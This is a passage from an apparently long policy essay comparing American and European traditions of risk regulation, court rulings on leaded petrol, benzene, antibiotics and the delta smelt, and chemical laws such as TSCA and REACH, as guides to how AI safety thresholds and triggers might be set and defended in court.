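The American scholar Robert Kagan gives litigation a larger role. He calls the American style of government "adversarial legalism". *The Same Only Different*, a review of his book on the subject, defines this as making and carrying out policy and resolving disputes through "party-and-lawyer-dominated legal contestation". Kagan argues that it arose largely because Americans in the late twentieth century wanted much more regulation but distrusted government and had divided its power among many institutions. Private parties and courts therefore took on work that a central bureaucracy does elsewhere.

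The Regulatory Review, an online publication on regulation, lists this style's traits, including complex rules, strong sanctions, frequent judicial review and legal uncertainty. The theory therefore predicts that American AI laws will be detailed and carry heavy penalties, and that developers and their critics will fight in court over whether a model has met a threshold. It would count against the theory if such laws took effect and companies settled their disagreements quietly with officials, as they more often do in Europe.

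Adversarial legalism does not predict whether a rule will be strict, because agencies face lawsuits both from manufacturers who consider a standard too demanding and from campaigners who consider it too weak. The threat of these lawsuits gives an agency a reason to assemble a large technical record before it acts, which may delay a rule without making it more lenient.

The legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher asks what makes an agency's decision legitimate. In *Risk Regulation and Administrative Constitutionalism* (2007), she uses case studies from five legal cultures to argue that legal disputes about risk are really disputes about how far law should create and limit officials' power. *The Enlightenment of Administrative Law* (Shapiro, Fisher and Wagner, 2012) describes two models of legitimate administration. Under the "rational-instrumental" model, scientific, technical and legal checks keep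 an agency accountable by preventing its staff from exercising discretion. Under the "deliberative-constitutive" model, legitimacy comes from the staff's professional expertise, their deliberation and the reasons they give.

Fisher's account predicts that a legislature with a rational-instrumental view will fix the threshold and the test in advance, while one with a deliberative view will set a broad aim and let expert staff decide, with reasons, which AI models need safeguards. Both views have a long history within the United States, so knowing the country is not enough to tell which one applies. The account is therefore less useful for ranking countries, but better able to explain why two agencies in the same capital behave differently. A fair test would first establish how much discretion an agency has in other fields and then predict its powers over AI. The prediction would fail if legislatures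 gave their most trusted and independent agencies a narrow, numerical mandate for AI.

### Judges, administrators and permission to act

Noga Morag-Levine, a law professor at Michigan State University, makes the strongest case that legal tradition still matters. *The History of Precaution* (Morag-Levine 2014) separates two ideas that are both called the "precautionary principle". Permissive precaution is the legal principle that the state may regulate an uncertain risk, and prescriptive precaution is the principle that it should regulate such a risk early and strictly. Lawyers compare the permissive version to a shield, because it protects regulators from challenge, and the prescriptive version to a sword, because others can use it to demand action.

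She traces disagreement over the permissive version to two older models of government. Under the common law of nuisance in Britain and the United States, anyone who claimed that an activity endangered health had to prove it in court. The continental model was called "police", which then meant the general administration of public welfare. It let officials decide what health required and which measures would protect it.

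Supporters of the two models clashed over Britain's Public Health Act of 1848, which created French-style boards of health while doctors still disagreed about whether and how filth caused disease. Joshua Toulmin Smith, a barrister who opposed the Act, argued that the burden of proof protected citizens from officials who used public health as a "specious disguise" for other aims. Plaintiffs make much the same argument in modern American lawsuits against agencies, whereas European courts have tended to defer to EU regulators who act on incomplete science.

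Morag-Levine's theory therefore applies mainly to two of the five questions: who judges and who bears the burden of proof. It predicts that courts will let an authority restrict an AI model on incomplete evidence where continental traditions are strong, and that courts in the United States will require the authority to show a substantial risk. The theory would fail if American judges routinely deferred to an agency acting on a speculative AI danger, or if European judges struck down AI measures for lack of proof.

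Administrative culture might well predict permissive precaution but not prescriptive precaution. Permission widens what a government may do, but politics still determines what it does. Officials with wide discretion can use it to leave a favoured industry alone. Even in the EU, attempts to use the precautionary principle in court to force stricter action have been rare and mostly unsuccessful. Morag-Levine leaves open whether wider discretion goes with stricter regulation.

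Her account may even imply that trigger-based rules are more useful in the United States than in Europe. An agency whose courts demand proof gains most from a rule that requires it to prove only a capability, while an authority that can already act on suspicion needs such a rule less. The United States could therefore be more likely than Europe to adopt triggers, despite its "sceptical" reputation and Europe's "precautionary" one.

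Britain is a difficulty for the theory because it is the home of the common law yet gives its regulators much more freedom than the United States does. Morag-Levine replies that British reformers borrowed heavily from the continent and that British judges could not strike down Acts of Parliament, whereas constitutional review and federalism helped the common-law approach survive in the United States. This history is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any common-law country with powerful regulators can be said to have absorbed continental ideas. To avoid this problem, researchers should measure how closely a country's courts review regulators in other fields before looking at its AI rules.

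The theory does not extend to war and defence, where the common law never required the same proof. Morag-Levine therefore does not count American precaution about terrorism against her view. A ban on releasing an AI model restricts a company's property, so the theory applies. But if a government treats the same model as a military threat, officials may not have to meet the usual burden of proof.

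### Vogel's argument from change

The political scientist David Vogel objects that culture is too stable to explain a reversal in American and European regulation. According to *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel 2003), many American health and environmental rules were stricter than European ones from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, after which the pattern reversed. During the 1960s, companies introduced nearly four times as many new medicines in Britain as in the United States, where approval was slower and more expensive. A 1983 comparison of sites for liquefied gas terminals found that the site Britain had approved in Scotland could not have met California's criteria, while any of the sites proposed in California could have met Britain's.

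Europe's faith in the state and America's suspicion of it existed in both periods. As Vogel put it in a later book, "a variable cannot be explained by a constant". He points instead to public opinion, the preferences of political leaders and the criteria officials use to evaluate policy. In Europe, voters grew more worried about consumer and environmental risks. In the United States, support for strict rules became more partisan, and officials put more weight on scientific proof and formal risk assessment.

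If Vogel is right, AI rules should change when public opinion or political leadership changes, whatever the country's traditions. They should tighten when voters become alarmed about AI and relax when new leaders doubt the danger. The explanation would fail if large swings in opinion and leadership left the rules unchanged.

The third factor is the weakest. A government that starts to demand more proof has already become less ready to act under uncertainty, so this change is partly what Vogel needs to explain. The dates also fit his explanation poorly. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow et al., 2013) points out that the United States adopted formal impact assessment at least a decade before 1990, while the EU adopted it from 2001. If such assessments restrain precaution, they should have done so in the United States before the supposed reversal and in Europe after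 it.

Morag-Levine answers the argument about constants by arguing that a lasting culture can produce a change when other conditions change. The EU required unanimity for most environmental laws until the Single European Act of 1986 allowed many to pass by qualified majority. Between 1989 and 1991 it enacted more environmental laws than in the previous twenty years. Its members' legal traditions may have favoured regulation all along, with the unanimity requirement holding it back.

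Morag-Levine also thinks Vogel's comparison begins too late. Finland banned matches made with white phosphorus, which destroyed factory workers' jaws, in 1872. Denmark, France, Switzerland and Britain followed by 1908. The United States acted only in 1912, with a prohibitive tax. She admits that such examples are anecdotal, but they suggest that the strict American rules of the 1970s may have been the exception. Given her reply, culture remains plausible as one cause among several, but predicting the date of an AI law also requires knowing when the government gained the capacity to pass it.

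### The particular risk, the industry and the party in power

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, doubts that there is a national pattern to explain. Wiener notes that Europe was stricter on genetically modified food and climate change, while the United States was stricter on fine-particle air pollution and mad cow disease in donated blood. Wiener and colleagues, drawing partly on a random sample of risks, trace such differences to particular crises, actors and institutions. On this view, a country's chemical laws should not predict its AI laws, and one government may be strict about AI-assisted weapons but relaxed about AI-assisted fraud. The view would be wrong if countries ranked in roughly the same order of strictness on chemicals, genetic engineering and AI.

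Researchers can easily find a crisis behind almost any law once it exists, so a fair test of Wiener's view would require specifying beforehand which kind of AI incident should produce which rule. Morag-Levine adds that Wiener measures how early and how strictly governments act, which does not show whether their courts would have allowed them to act sooner. Both could be right, since Wiener is describing outcomes and Morag-Levine is describing legal powers.

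A simpler explanation is that governments go easier on dangers that their own companies profit from. Vogel reports that in the late 1970s only two European countries, Norway and Sweden, banned ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans, and neither made CFCs. The European Community agreed to a 30 percent cut, a figure it may have chosen because industry could meet it easily. But the United States banned most of these aerosols even though the ban affected nearly $3 billion worth of household products. Jasanoff accepts that economic interest explains some cases, such as the muted opposition to nuclear power in France, which depends on it, but she objects that European precaution often burdens Europe's own industry.

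For AI, this explanation predicts stricter rules where there are few leading developers, and rules that require disclosure rather than a stop where there are many. California's SB 53 fits the second prediction, since a legislature that wanted to regulate several of the largest developers without driving them away might well choose a disclosure law.

Party control can matter even when culture and industry stay the same. Vogel attributes part of the American retreat from strict regulation to Republican control of Congress. Yet Republicans favored precaution for some technologies. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning, including for medical research, six months after Britain's House of Lords had endorsed creating embryos for research. Jasanoff attributes the House vote to the abortion politics of the Republican right. Party control may therefore be a better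 predictor of which technologies worry a government than of its general attitude to uncertainty.

American states are a useful test of whether party control drives AI policy, since they share much of their legal culture but elect different parties. If it does, states governed by different parties should answer the five questions differently, and a state's answers should change after a different party takes over. Similar laws under both parties would be evidence against this explanation.

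### Copying and the supposed rights culture of EU law

Governments also borrow from one another, which Wiener calls "hybridization". The EU, for example, adopted impact assessment after the United States did. Market power can drive borrowing as much as persuasion does. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the spread of EU rules beyond Europe the "Brussels Effect". According to Mei and Sag's *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), multinational companies comply because the EU market is too large to ignore and separate standards are expensive. Smaller countries align their laws to make trade easier.

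If copying drives AI law, later rules should resemble earlier ones in their wording and thresholds, especially in countries that trade heavily with the originator. Similar rules should also appear in countries with very different cultures. The explanation would fail if later adopters gave their own answers to most of the five questions. Copying also complicates every other test, because when one country takes its compute threshold from another, the two laws are not independent evidence of what their cultures prefer.

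Mei and Sag mainly dispute the view, which they associate above all with Bradford, that the EU regulates AI because it has a distinctive culture of rights. They accept that the AI Act refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights about fifteen times, but they interpret these rights as instruments for managing risk and keeping a politically fragmented continent stable, a concern they trace to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. They compare European and American law on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation, and conclude that the EU's framework is not meaningfully based on rights.

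The two readings predict different rules. A law built on rights should attach duties to what a system does to a person and let that person seek a remedy, whereas a law built on stability should attach duties to the scale of a possible disruption and let an authority judge it. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk fits the second description better, since it is based on the amount of computation and applies whether or not anyone's rights have been violated. That supports Mei and Sag on frontier models, although none of their five comparisons covers such models.

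Their alternative is still a cultural explanation, and it would fit almost any safety law. Nearly all such laws manage risk and aim at stability, including those in countries that had no part in the Peace of Westphalia. If scholars can trace either a rights culture or a stability culture to European history, depending on how they interpret the finished law, that history did not predict the law. A better test is whether countries without that history, such as South Korea, chose different triggers and burdens of proof in their own AI laws.

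## What courts require before a regulator may act

If legal tradition shapes regulation, American judges should demand more proof of danger than European judges before letting a regulator act. Rulings since the 1970s on leaded petrol, benzene and farm antibiotics can test that prediction, because in each case the judges had to decide how much evidence was enough.

### Leaded petrol and the risk of harm

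The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued. Ethyl argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable.

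EPA could not have supplied such proof. Everyone agreed that lead is toxic in high concentrations and that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. People also took in lead from food, and some children took it in from old paint, so nobody could tell where the lead in a person's blood had come from. Researchers had no unexposed group for comparison because the whole population breathed lead, and they could not ethically poison volunteers. AI testers face a similar limit, since nobody can run the ideal experiment on weapons advice.

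In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the EPA's rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it. They refused to set a minimum probability because danger depends on both likelihood and severity. A small chance of a great harm can therefore justify regulation. This is close to multiplying probability by harm (p × H), as in decision theory, although the judges did not make the EPA calculate either number. The agency could draw conclusions from "suspected, but not completely substantiated, relationships between facts", but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

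Ethyl also wanted EPA to judge the lead from petrol in isolation. The court refused because the agency could then rarely have regulated any single source. An AI developer might argue that its model adds little to what search engines and rival models already offer. Under the reasoning in *Ethyl*, an agency could answer that the combined danger matters and that the model is the part it can most easily control. This test would be easier for the agency to meet than the marginal-risk standard that some AI researchers proposed in 2024.

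How much proof the court required depended largely on the wording of the statute. Another section of the same Act covered pollutants with an "adverse effect" on health, which the D.C. Circuit interpreted as requiring actual harm. Listing a pollutant under that section forced the states to control it on a fixed timetable, regardless of cost. Congress had put a precautionary rule and a harm-based rule in the same law, and had required more proof for the more disruptive action.

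### Benzene and the finding of significant risk

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the *Benzene* case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures of 10 ppm or less. Under its general policy for substances that cause cancer, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and it set the limit as low as companies could manage.

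The Court struck down the new limit, again by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that a "safe" workplace need not be free of risk. Before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. It could not instead make industry prove safety.

Stevens gave two examples of what he meant by significant. If the odds that a drink of chlorinated water will cause a fatal cancer are one in a billion, the risk is clearly not significant. If the odds are one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene will be fatal, a reasonable person might well want to act. Stevens left the agency to decide where a risk becomes significant within this millionfold range. Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains these examples, but OSHA has since used one in a thousand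 as a guide.

In the same part of the opinion, Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show it was "more likely than not" that a significant risk existed. The harm itself could still be unlikely. Under this test, an authority could act on a flagged AI model from the earlier worked example, provided it had evidence for the 14 percent chance of harm. That evidence would be hard to find, since nobody has observed how often such models lead to catastrophes. However, Stevens allowed OSHA to err towards overprotection if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported its assumptions.

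OSHA might have won with a different argument. One estimate available to the agency implied that the lower limit would save two lives every six years in a workforce of 30,000. Over a 45-year working life, that is a risk of about one in 2,000 per worker, not far from Stevens's second example. But OSHA had never found a risk of this size significant. It later produced its own risk estimates and adopted the 1 ppm limit in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

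Wiener describes *Benzene* as a turn away from the precaution of *Ethyl*, and credits it with helping to spread formal risk assessment through American agencies. The two rulings are closer than this suggests, because EPA had found that lead posed "a significant risk of harm", the kind of finding OSHA skipped for benzene.

Stevens also described a compromise that resembles a trigger-based rule. If OSHA could justify no limit stricter than 5 ppm, it could still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less, and lower the limit if the results showed that it was too high. But the need to find a significant risk can hold an agency back, as in a case about cottonseed oil mills that the U.S. Department of Justice later described in a brief. Medical experts unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to gather evidence about the dust they breathed. In 1985,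 however, the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower exposure limits would reduce.

### Hard-look review and the end of *Chevron* deference

An American agency must also defend its reasoning. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, judges must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The majority in *Ethyl* called this standard highly deferential but still required a "searching and careful" inquiry into the evidence, especially in technical cases. Lawyers call this more demanding scrutiny hard-look review.

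The best-known example is the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision. The government had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, and it lost because it had not properly considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Hard-look review can therefore protect existing safety rules from hasty repeal, as well as companies from hasty new rules.

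Courts vary in how closely they review agency decisions. In a 1983 case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But in *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991), an appeals court overturned most of EPA's ban on asbestos. Morag-Levine traces this closer scrutiny, known as hard-look review, to the common law of nuisance.

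Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), judges also accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's expertise. *Loper Bright* did not end deference to agencies on questions of fact, and Congress can still give an agency discretion explicitly, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" limits.

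*Ethyl* might well come out the same way today, because the judges concluded that EPA's interpretation of "endanger" was correct, as well as deferring to it. *Loper Bright* matters more to an agency that wants to apply an older statute to AI. A judge would now decide without deferring to the agency whether a chatbot's advice counts as a "hazard" under a product-safety law, because that is a question of what the statute means. The agency would still get some leeway on questions of fact, such as whether a particular model can coach a novice through making a weapon. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has also needed clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance, which would probably include whether to license frontier models.

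### *Pfizer* and the bar on hypothetical risks

European judges faced a similar problem in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Farmers added small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Virginiamycin belongs to the streptogramins, a class of antibiotics that doctors also use to treat human infections. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed after the Danish Veterinary Laboratory warned that resistance could pass from animals to people (Segnana, *The Precautionary Principle*, 2002). The laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins.

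The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and held that nobody could make a full risk assessment without figures on how much resistance came from livestock. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats, which the committee dismissed as adding nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban. The court's president refused, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

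Pfizer lost the main case too. The judges held that EU institutions could act before the "reality and seriousness" of a risk became fully apparent. The institutions could decide how much risk society should accept, and the court would intervene only if they made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion. The judges cited three studies that supported a link between virginiamycin in feed and resistance in people. They also gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance is virtually irreversible.

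This deference had limits. A ban could not rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk", and the institutions could not aim for zero risk. Before banning a product, they had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as possible from independent experts. They could reject the experts' advice only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality. The court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), explains that the authority with political responsibility, not the scientists, decides whether to ban a product.

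The judges applied these conditions leniently. Segnana notes that they did not regard the committee's brief dismissal of the rat study as a proper scientific opinion, but excused this because the institutions already knew enough to assess the study. In a companion case, they upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, even though the committee had given no opinion on it, because evidence about related antibiotics was enough. By the same reasoning, an AI authority could probably use tests of similar models to justify restricting a model that nobody had fully tested.

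The court largely reaffirmed the principles in the European Commission's February 2000 communication on the precautionary principle. The Commission wanted any precautionary measure to start from a scientific evaluation, be proportionate to the desired level of protection, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to revision as knowledge improved. It noted that companies already bear the burden of proof for products that need approval before sale, such as medicines and pesticides. For other products, it thought authorities might place the burden on the producer case by case. The US State Department replied with what Wiener calls "a long list of skeptical questions", and the two sides later argued about precaution at the World Trade Organization in a dispute over genetically modified crops. Yet American regulators also start from scientific evaluation and weigh costs and benefits.

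*Pfizer* and *Benzene* differ most in how the judges treated expert advice. OSHA lost even though its own research arm had recommended the 1 ppm limit, while the Council won without its scientific committee's support for a ban. That fits the prediction that European judges are more permissive, but one changed vote would have reversed either American ruling. Legal culture may influence how much proof judges demand, but judges who share a legal culture can still be narrowly divided.

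European judges sometimes rule against a lenient regulator because a fixed numerical limit was exceeded. In 2007 Sweden persuaded the same court to annul the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because a study had recorded a worker's exposure above the permitted level. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that the judges have followed a "quantitative threshold approach" in such challenges, which it considers legally sound but too narrow to reflect the purpose of precaution.

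### When a trigger is definite enough to enforce

American judges have reviewed triggers directly in disputes over endangered species. Officials often approve a project on condition that someone monitors its effects and responds if the species declines. This method, which they call adaptive management, has the same structure as an if-then commitment.

The delta smelt is a fish found only in the estuary inland from San Francisco Bay, where pumps that supply farms and cities can kill it. In 2005 the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that continued pumping would not jeopardise the species. It relied partly on a plan with triggers, such as the number of smelt caught at the pumps. When monitoring showed that a trigger had been met, a working group had to meet and consider whether to recommend a response, such as less pumping, and managers had to reply to any recommendation.

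Environmental groups sued, and in *NRDC v. Kempthorne* (2007) a federal judge in California, Oliver Wanger, ruled that the plan was too uncertain to support the Service's conclusion. He called it "in substance an organizational flow chart". The plan required meetings but did not require anyone to protect the fish. The working group did not have to recommend anything, and managers did not have to follow its recommendations.

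California's water department argued that the plan had to be flexible because nobody could estimate the size of the smelt population or fully explain why it rose and fell. The trigger for young smelt was set at zero, so a single fish could activate it, and officials had meant it mainly to prompt closer attention. The department also offered evidence that operators had responded to triggers twice in 2005, but Wanger excluded it because it came after the decision under review.

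The judge accepted that adaptive management needs some flexibility, and pointed to a plan near Sacramento that let officials adjust a fee on developers as they learned more about local wildlife. But earlier court rulings required protective measures to be specific and reasonably certain to happen, and the smelt plan had no measurable goals, required actions or deadlines.

The Service's 2008 replacement plan was much more definite about when operators had to comply. One rule limited how strongly the pumps could reverse the flow of nearby rivers. It could take effect when the water reached 12°C or when someone found a female smelt that had already spawned, and it ended on 30 June or when the water reached 25°C.

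Precise numbers gave opponents something new to challenge. Another rule required enough river flow in autumn to keep salty water from moving too far inland. In wet years, the edge of the salty water had to stay within 74 kilometres of the Golden Gate Bridge. *The Consolidated Delta Smelt Cases* (2011) records an estimate that this rule could reduce water users' supply by 300,000 to 670,000 acre-feet, depending on the weather. Wanger had already found in 2010 that the Service had not adequately justified such exact distances. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2014 and deferred to the Service. An agency that sets the definite trigger *Kempthorne* requires should therefore expect to defend every number in it.

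An AI company's safety framework could have the same defect as the first smelt plan. If the company promises only that its safety board will meet when a model reaches a threshold, the board can meet and approve the release without breaking that promise. A promise to withhold the model until an outside tester has confirmed that specified safeguards work would be much easier to enforce. *Kempthorne* does not apply to purely voluntary frameworks, but a court could apply similar reasoning if an agency relied on one to approve a model.

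### Thresholds set by a statute or by an agency

If Congress required safeguards for any AI model that helps at least a stated share of amateurs complete a named laboratory task, the *Benzene* test would not apply. That test limits what an agency may do under a particular statute, and Congress can legislate without such a finding. Developers could still raise constitutional objections, but otherwise a court would mainly decide whether the model met the condition. A vaguer threshold, such as "meaningful assistance" to an attacker, would leave more to judges, who after *Loper Bright* would decide for themselves what the phrase meant.

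If an agency with a general duty to prevent "unreasonable risks" set the same threshold on its own, it would have to persuade a court that its statute covers AI models and probably that the risk is significant. It would also have to explain why it chose that task and that pass rate, which would be difficult while the science of AI testing is immature, even if judges gave the agency some leeway.

An American agency would have the most trouble defending a rule that requires safeguards unless the developer can rule out the capability, because such a rule closely resembles OSHA's policy on benzene. Congress, however, can place that burden of proof on companies, as it has long done for new medicines. A strict AI trigger is therefore much safer from legal challenge if Congress writes it.

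The distinction matters less in the EU, where *Pfizer* lets institutions act on incomplete evidence once they have assessed the science. They still need a legal basis for their powers, and judges check that legislation is proportionate. An EU authority could probably defend a capability threshold with a few credible studies, but not with a scenario that nobody had investigated.

Court rulings show only what a regulator may do, which can differ greatly from what it chooses to do. EPA had the power to restrict leaded petrol from 1970, but issued its final rule in November 1973, after an environmental group obtained a court order requiring a decision within 30 days. Legislators can also change the standard of proof. Congress put two different standards into the Clean Air Act, and it could similarly allow an AI agency to act on any plausible danger or require it to wait for injuries. Past rulings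 are therefore a better guide to what agencies can do under existing statutes than to what a new AI law will contain.

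## Chemical laws in the United States and Europe

Chemical regulation shows what governments have done with similar powers over half a century. In the 1970s the United States and Europe each had tens of thousands of industrial chemicals on sale, and companies had tested few of them for long-term health effects. A hypothetical example is a coating ingredient that a company sells at 50 tonnes a year, with no evidence that it is either dangerous or safe.

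### An untested chemical under the 1976 American law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 lets EPA regulate industrial chemicals that pose an "unreasonable risk". EPA's options for the coating ingredient depended first on the chemical's age.

If the ingredient was new, the company had to notify EPA 90 days before making it. The company submitted any test results it already had but did not have to run new tests, and it could start production if EPA raised no objection in time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15 percent of these notices included health or safety test data.

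If the ingredient was already on sale when EPA compiled its first inventory, the company did not have to send a notice. EPA could still order tests on the roughly 62,000 chemicals in this group, but it first had to find that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", or that companies made so much of it that many people were exposed. EPA later set the threshold for large production at a million pounds a year, or about 450 tonnes, so 50 tonnes would not qualify. The agency therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could demand the tests that would reveal the risk. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem in AI policy.

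At this stage, the process of writing regulations held up chemical testing more than American judges did. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA could order tests if it had a more than theoretical basis for suspecting a risk. But EPA had to write a separate regulation for each set of tests, which GAO found could take two to ten years. By 2005 the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Rothschild (2024), in a history of the law, finds that companies have still never tested the vast majority of chemicals for safety.

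### The asbestos ban

EPA had to meet a higher standard to restrict a chemical. It needed "substantial evidence" of an unreasonable risk, and it had to choose the "least burdensome" rule that would give adequate protection. Asbestos should have been an easy case, because decades of studies of workers had shown that it causes lung cancer and mesothelioma. EPA spent ten years on a rule, issued in 1989, that banned almost all asbestos products in stages.

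In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. EPA had estimated that the rule would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether one discounts future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or about $2 million to $5 million per life. That is not extravagant, but the judges looked at individual products and found much higher costs per life saved. For one product, the ban would cost $23.7 million and save less than a third of a life.

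The judges also faulted EPA for comparing a ban only with doing nothing. They said it should have started with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and worked up to stricter ones, estimating costs and benefits at each step. It also had to consider whether the substitutes were dangerous, since brakes made without asbestos might fail more often.

EPA could at least have attempted these calculations for asbestos, but not for the coating ingredient, because nobody knew whether the ingredient was harmful. Rothschild reports that TSCA came to be seen as a dead letter, and that for about 25 years after the ruling EPA gave up using it to ban chemicals.

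The judges upheld the ban only for new uses of asbestos and for products that manufacturers had already stopped making, and the government had to ask the court to clarify which products these were. So even for a proven carcinogen, EPA found it much easier to stop a use that nobody yet depended on.

### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress overhauled TSCA in 2016, and the House of Representatives passed the bill 403 to 12. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, an analysis by the American law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the asbestos ruling as one of the reasons for the overhaul.

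EPA must now make a decision on every new chemical before a company can sell it, so a company can no longer go ahead just because EPA has not responded. For an older chemical, EPA can order tests when it needs the data for an evaluation, without first finding a risk. It must decide whether the risk is unreasonable without considering cost, which it considers only when choosing a restriction. The reform also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and set deadlines. EPA must have at least 20 evaluations under way at a time, finish each within three and a half years, and then normally issue any restrictions within two years.

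About 42,000 chemicals are in active use in the United States, and at the minimum pace EPA would need more than 7,000 years to evaluate them all. Many will never need a full evaluation, but EPA could still take a very long time to reach the coating ingredient. By the end of 2024, eight years after EPA chose its first ten chemicals, it had issued final restrictions on five of them. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) counts another fourteen chemicals for which EPA must propose rules.

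In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit also struck down one of these restrictions, EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. Researchers had linked the solvent to 85 deaths in the United States between 1980 and 2018, so the question was how far the danger extended. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) explains that EPA had banned 40 of 53 uses and limited exposure in the rest to 2 parts per million over an eight-hour day, compared with OSHA's limit of 25. The judges held that EPA had to assess the risk of each use separately rather than find that the chemical as a whole was dangerous. They also found too little evidence for EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) notes that TSCA's "substantial evidence" standard is more demanding than the standard for most other agency decisions.

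Under that ruling, an AI law that copied TSCA's wording might require an agency to prove the danger of each use of a model separately. A general-purpose AI model has far more than 53 uses, yet a safeguard such as keeping the model's weights secure protects against many misuses at once.

The same standard can also push an agency towards stricter rules. In *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. USEPA* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some kinds of exposure unregulated. The court left the rule in force while EPA rewrote it.

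EPA's second asbestos ban, issued in March 2024, has so far survived. Industry groups argued that it was too strict, while unions and health organisations argued that it was not strict enough. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in November because none of the challengers had properly shown a right to sue, and it did not decide whether EPA's evidence was good enough (*Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026).

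### "No data, no market"

The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, takes the opposite approach. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its properties. The regulation calls this principle "no data, no market", and it applies to both old and new chemicals. The amount of data required grows with the company's annual tonnage.

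| Tonnes per company per year | Main data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, a test for mutations in bacteria, short-term toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study, screening for effects on reproduction, a chemical safety report |
| 100 | A 90-day animal study, tests for harm to the developing foetus, long-term toxicity to aquatic life |
| 1,000 | A larger reproductive study, further tests on development, sometimes a cancer study |

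The company selling 50 tonnes of the coating ingredient must supply the data in the first two rows. If its sales pass 100 tonnes, it must also supply the data in the third. It can sometimes use results from a similar substance instead of doing a new animal test.

To register a substance, a company must explain how users can control its risks, but it does not need ECHA's approval, and a worrying test result does not automatically stop sales. In the terms used for AI rules, registration is a testing and disclosure duty with a quantitative trigger.

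REACH has two stronger tools, authorisation and restriction. Authorisation is a form of licensing in which officials list a substance of very high concern, such as one that causes cancer, and after a set date companies may use it only with permission for a specific purpose. About 60 substances are on this list, and about 250 are candidates for it. A restriction limits or bans a substance at any tonnage, but the authorities have to show an unacceptable risk. So even under REACH, the authorities bear the burden of proof when they want to ban a substance that is not on the authorisation list. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages.

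Companies registered older chemicals in stages, mostly starting with the largest tonnages. By the last deadline, in May 2018, about 13,600 companies had registered 21,551 substances. The European Commission had forecast in 2003 that the system would cost the chemical industry about €2.3 billion over eleven years, which works out at roughly €100,000 per registered substance. ECHA originally had to check only 5 percent of registrations in each tonnage band, but the EU raised this to 20 percent after the agency found widespread gaps in the data.

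European law therefore differs greatly from TSCA on testing but much less on bans. Europe obtained at least basic data on more than 20,000 substances in eleven years, while the United States required tests on fewer than 200 in nearly three decades.

### What tonnage misses

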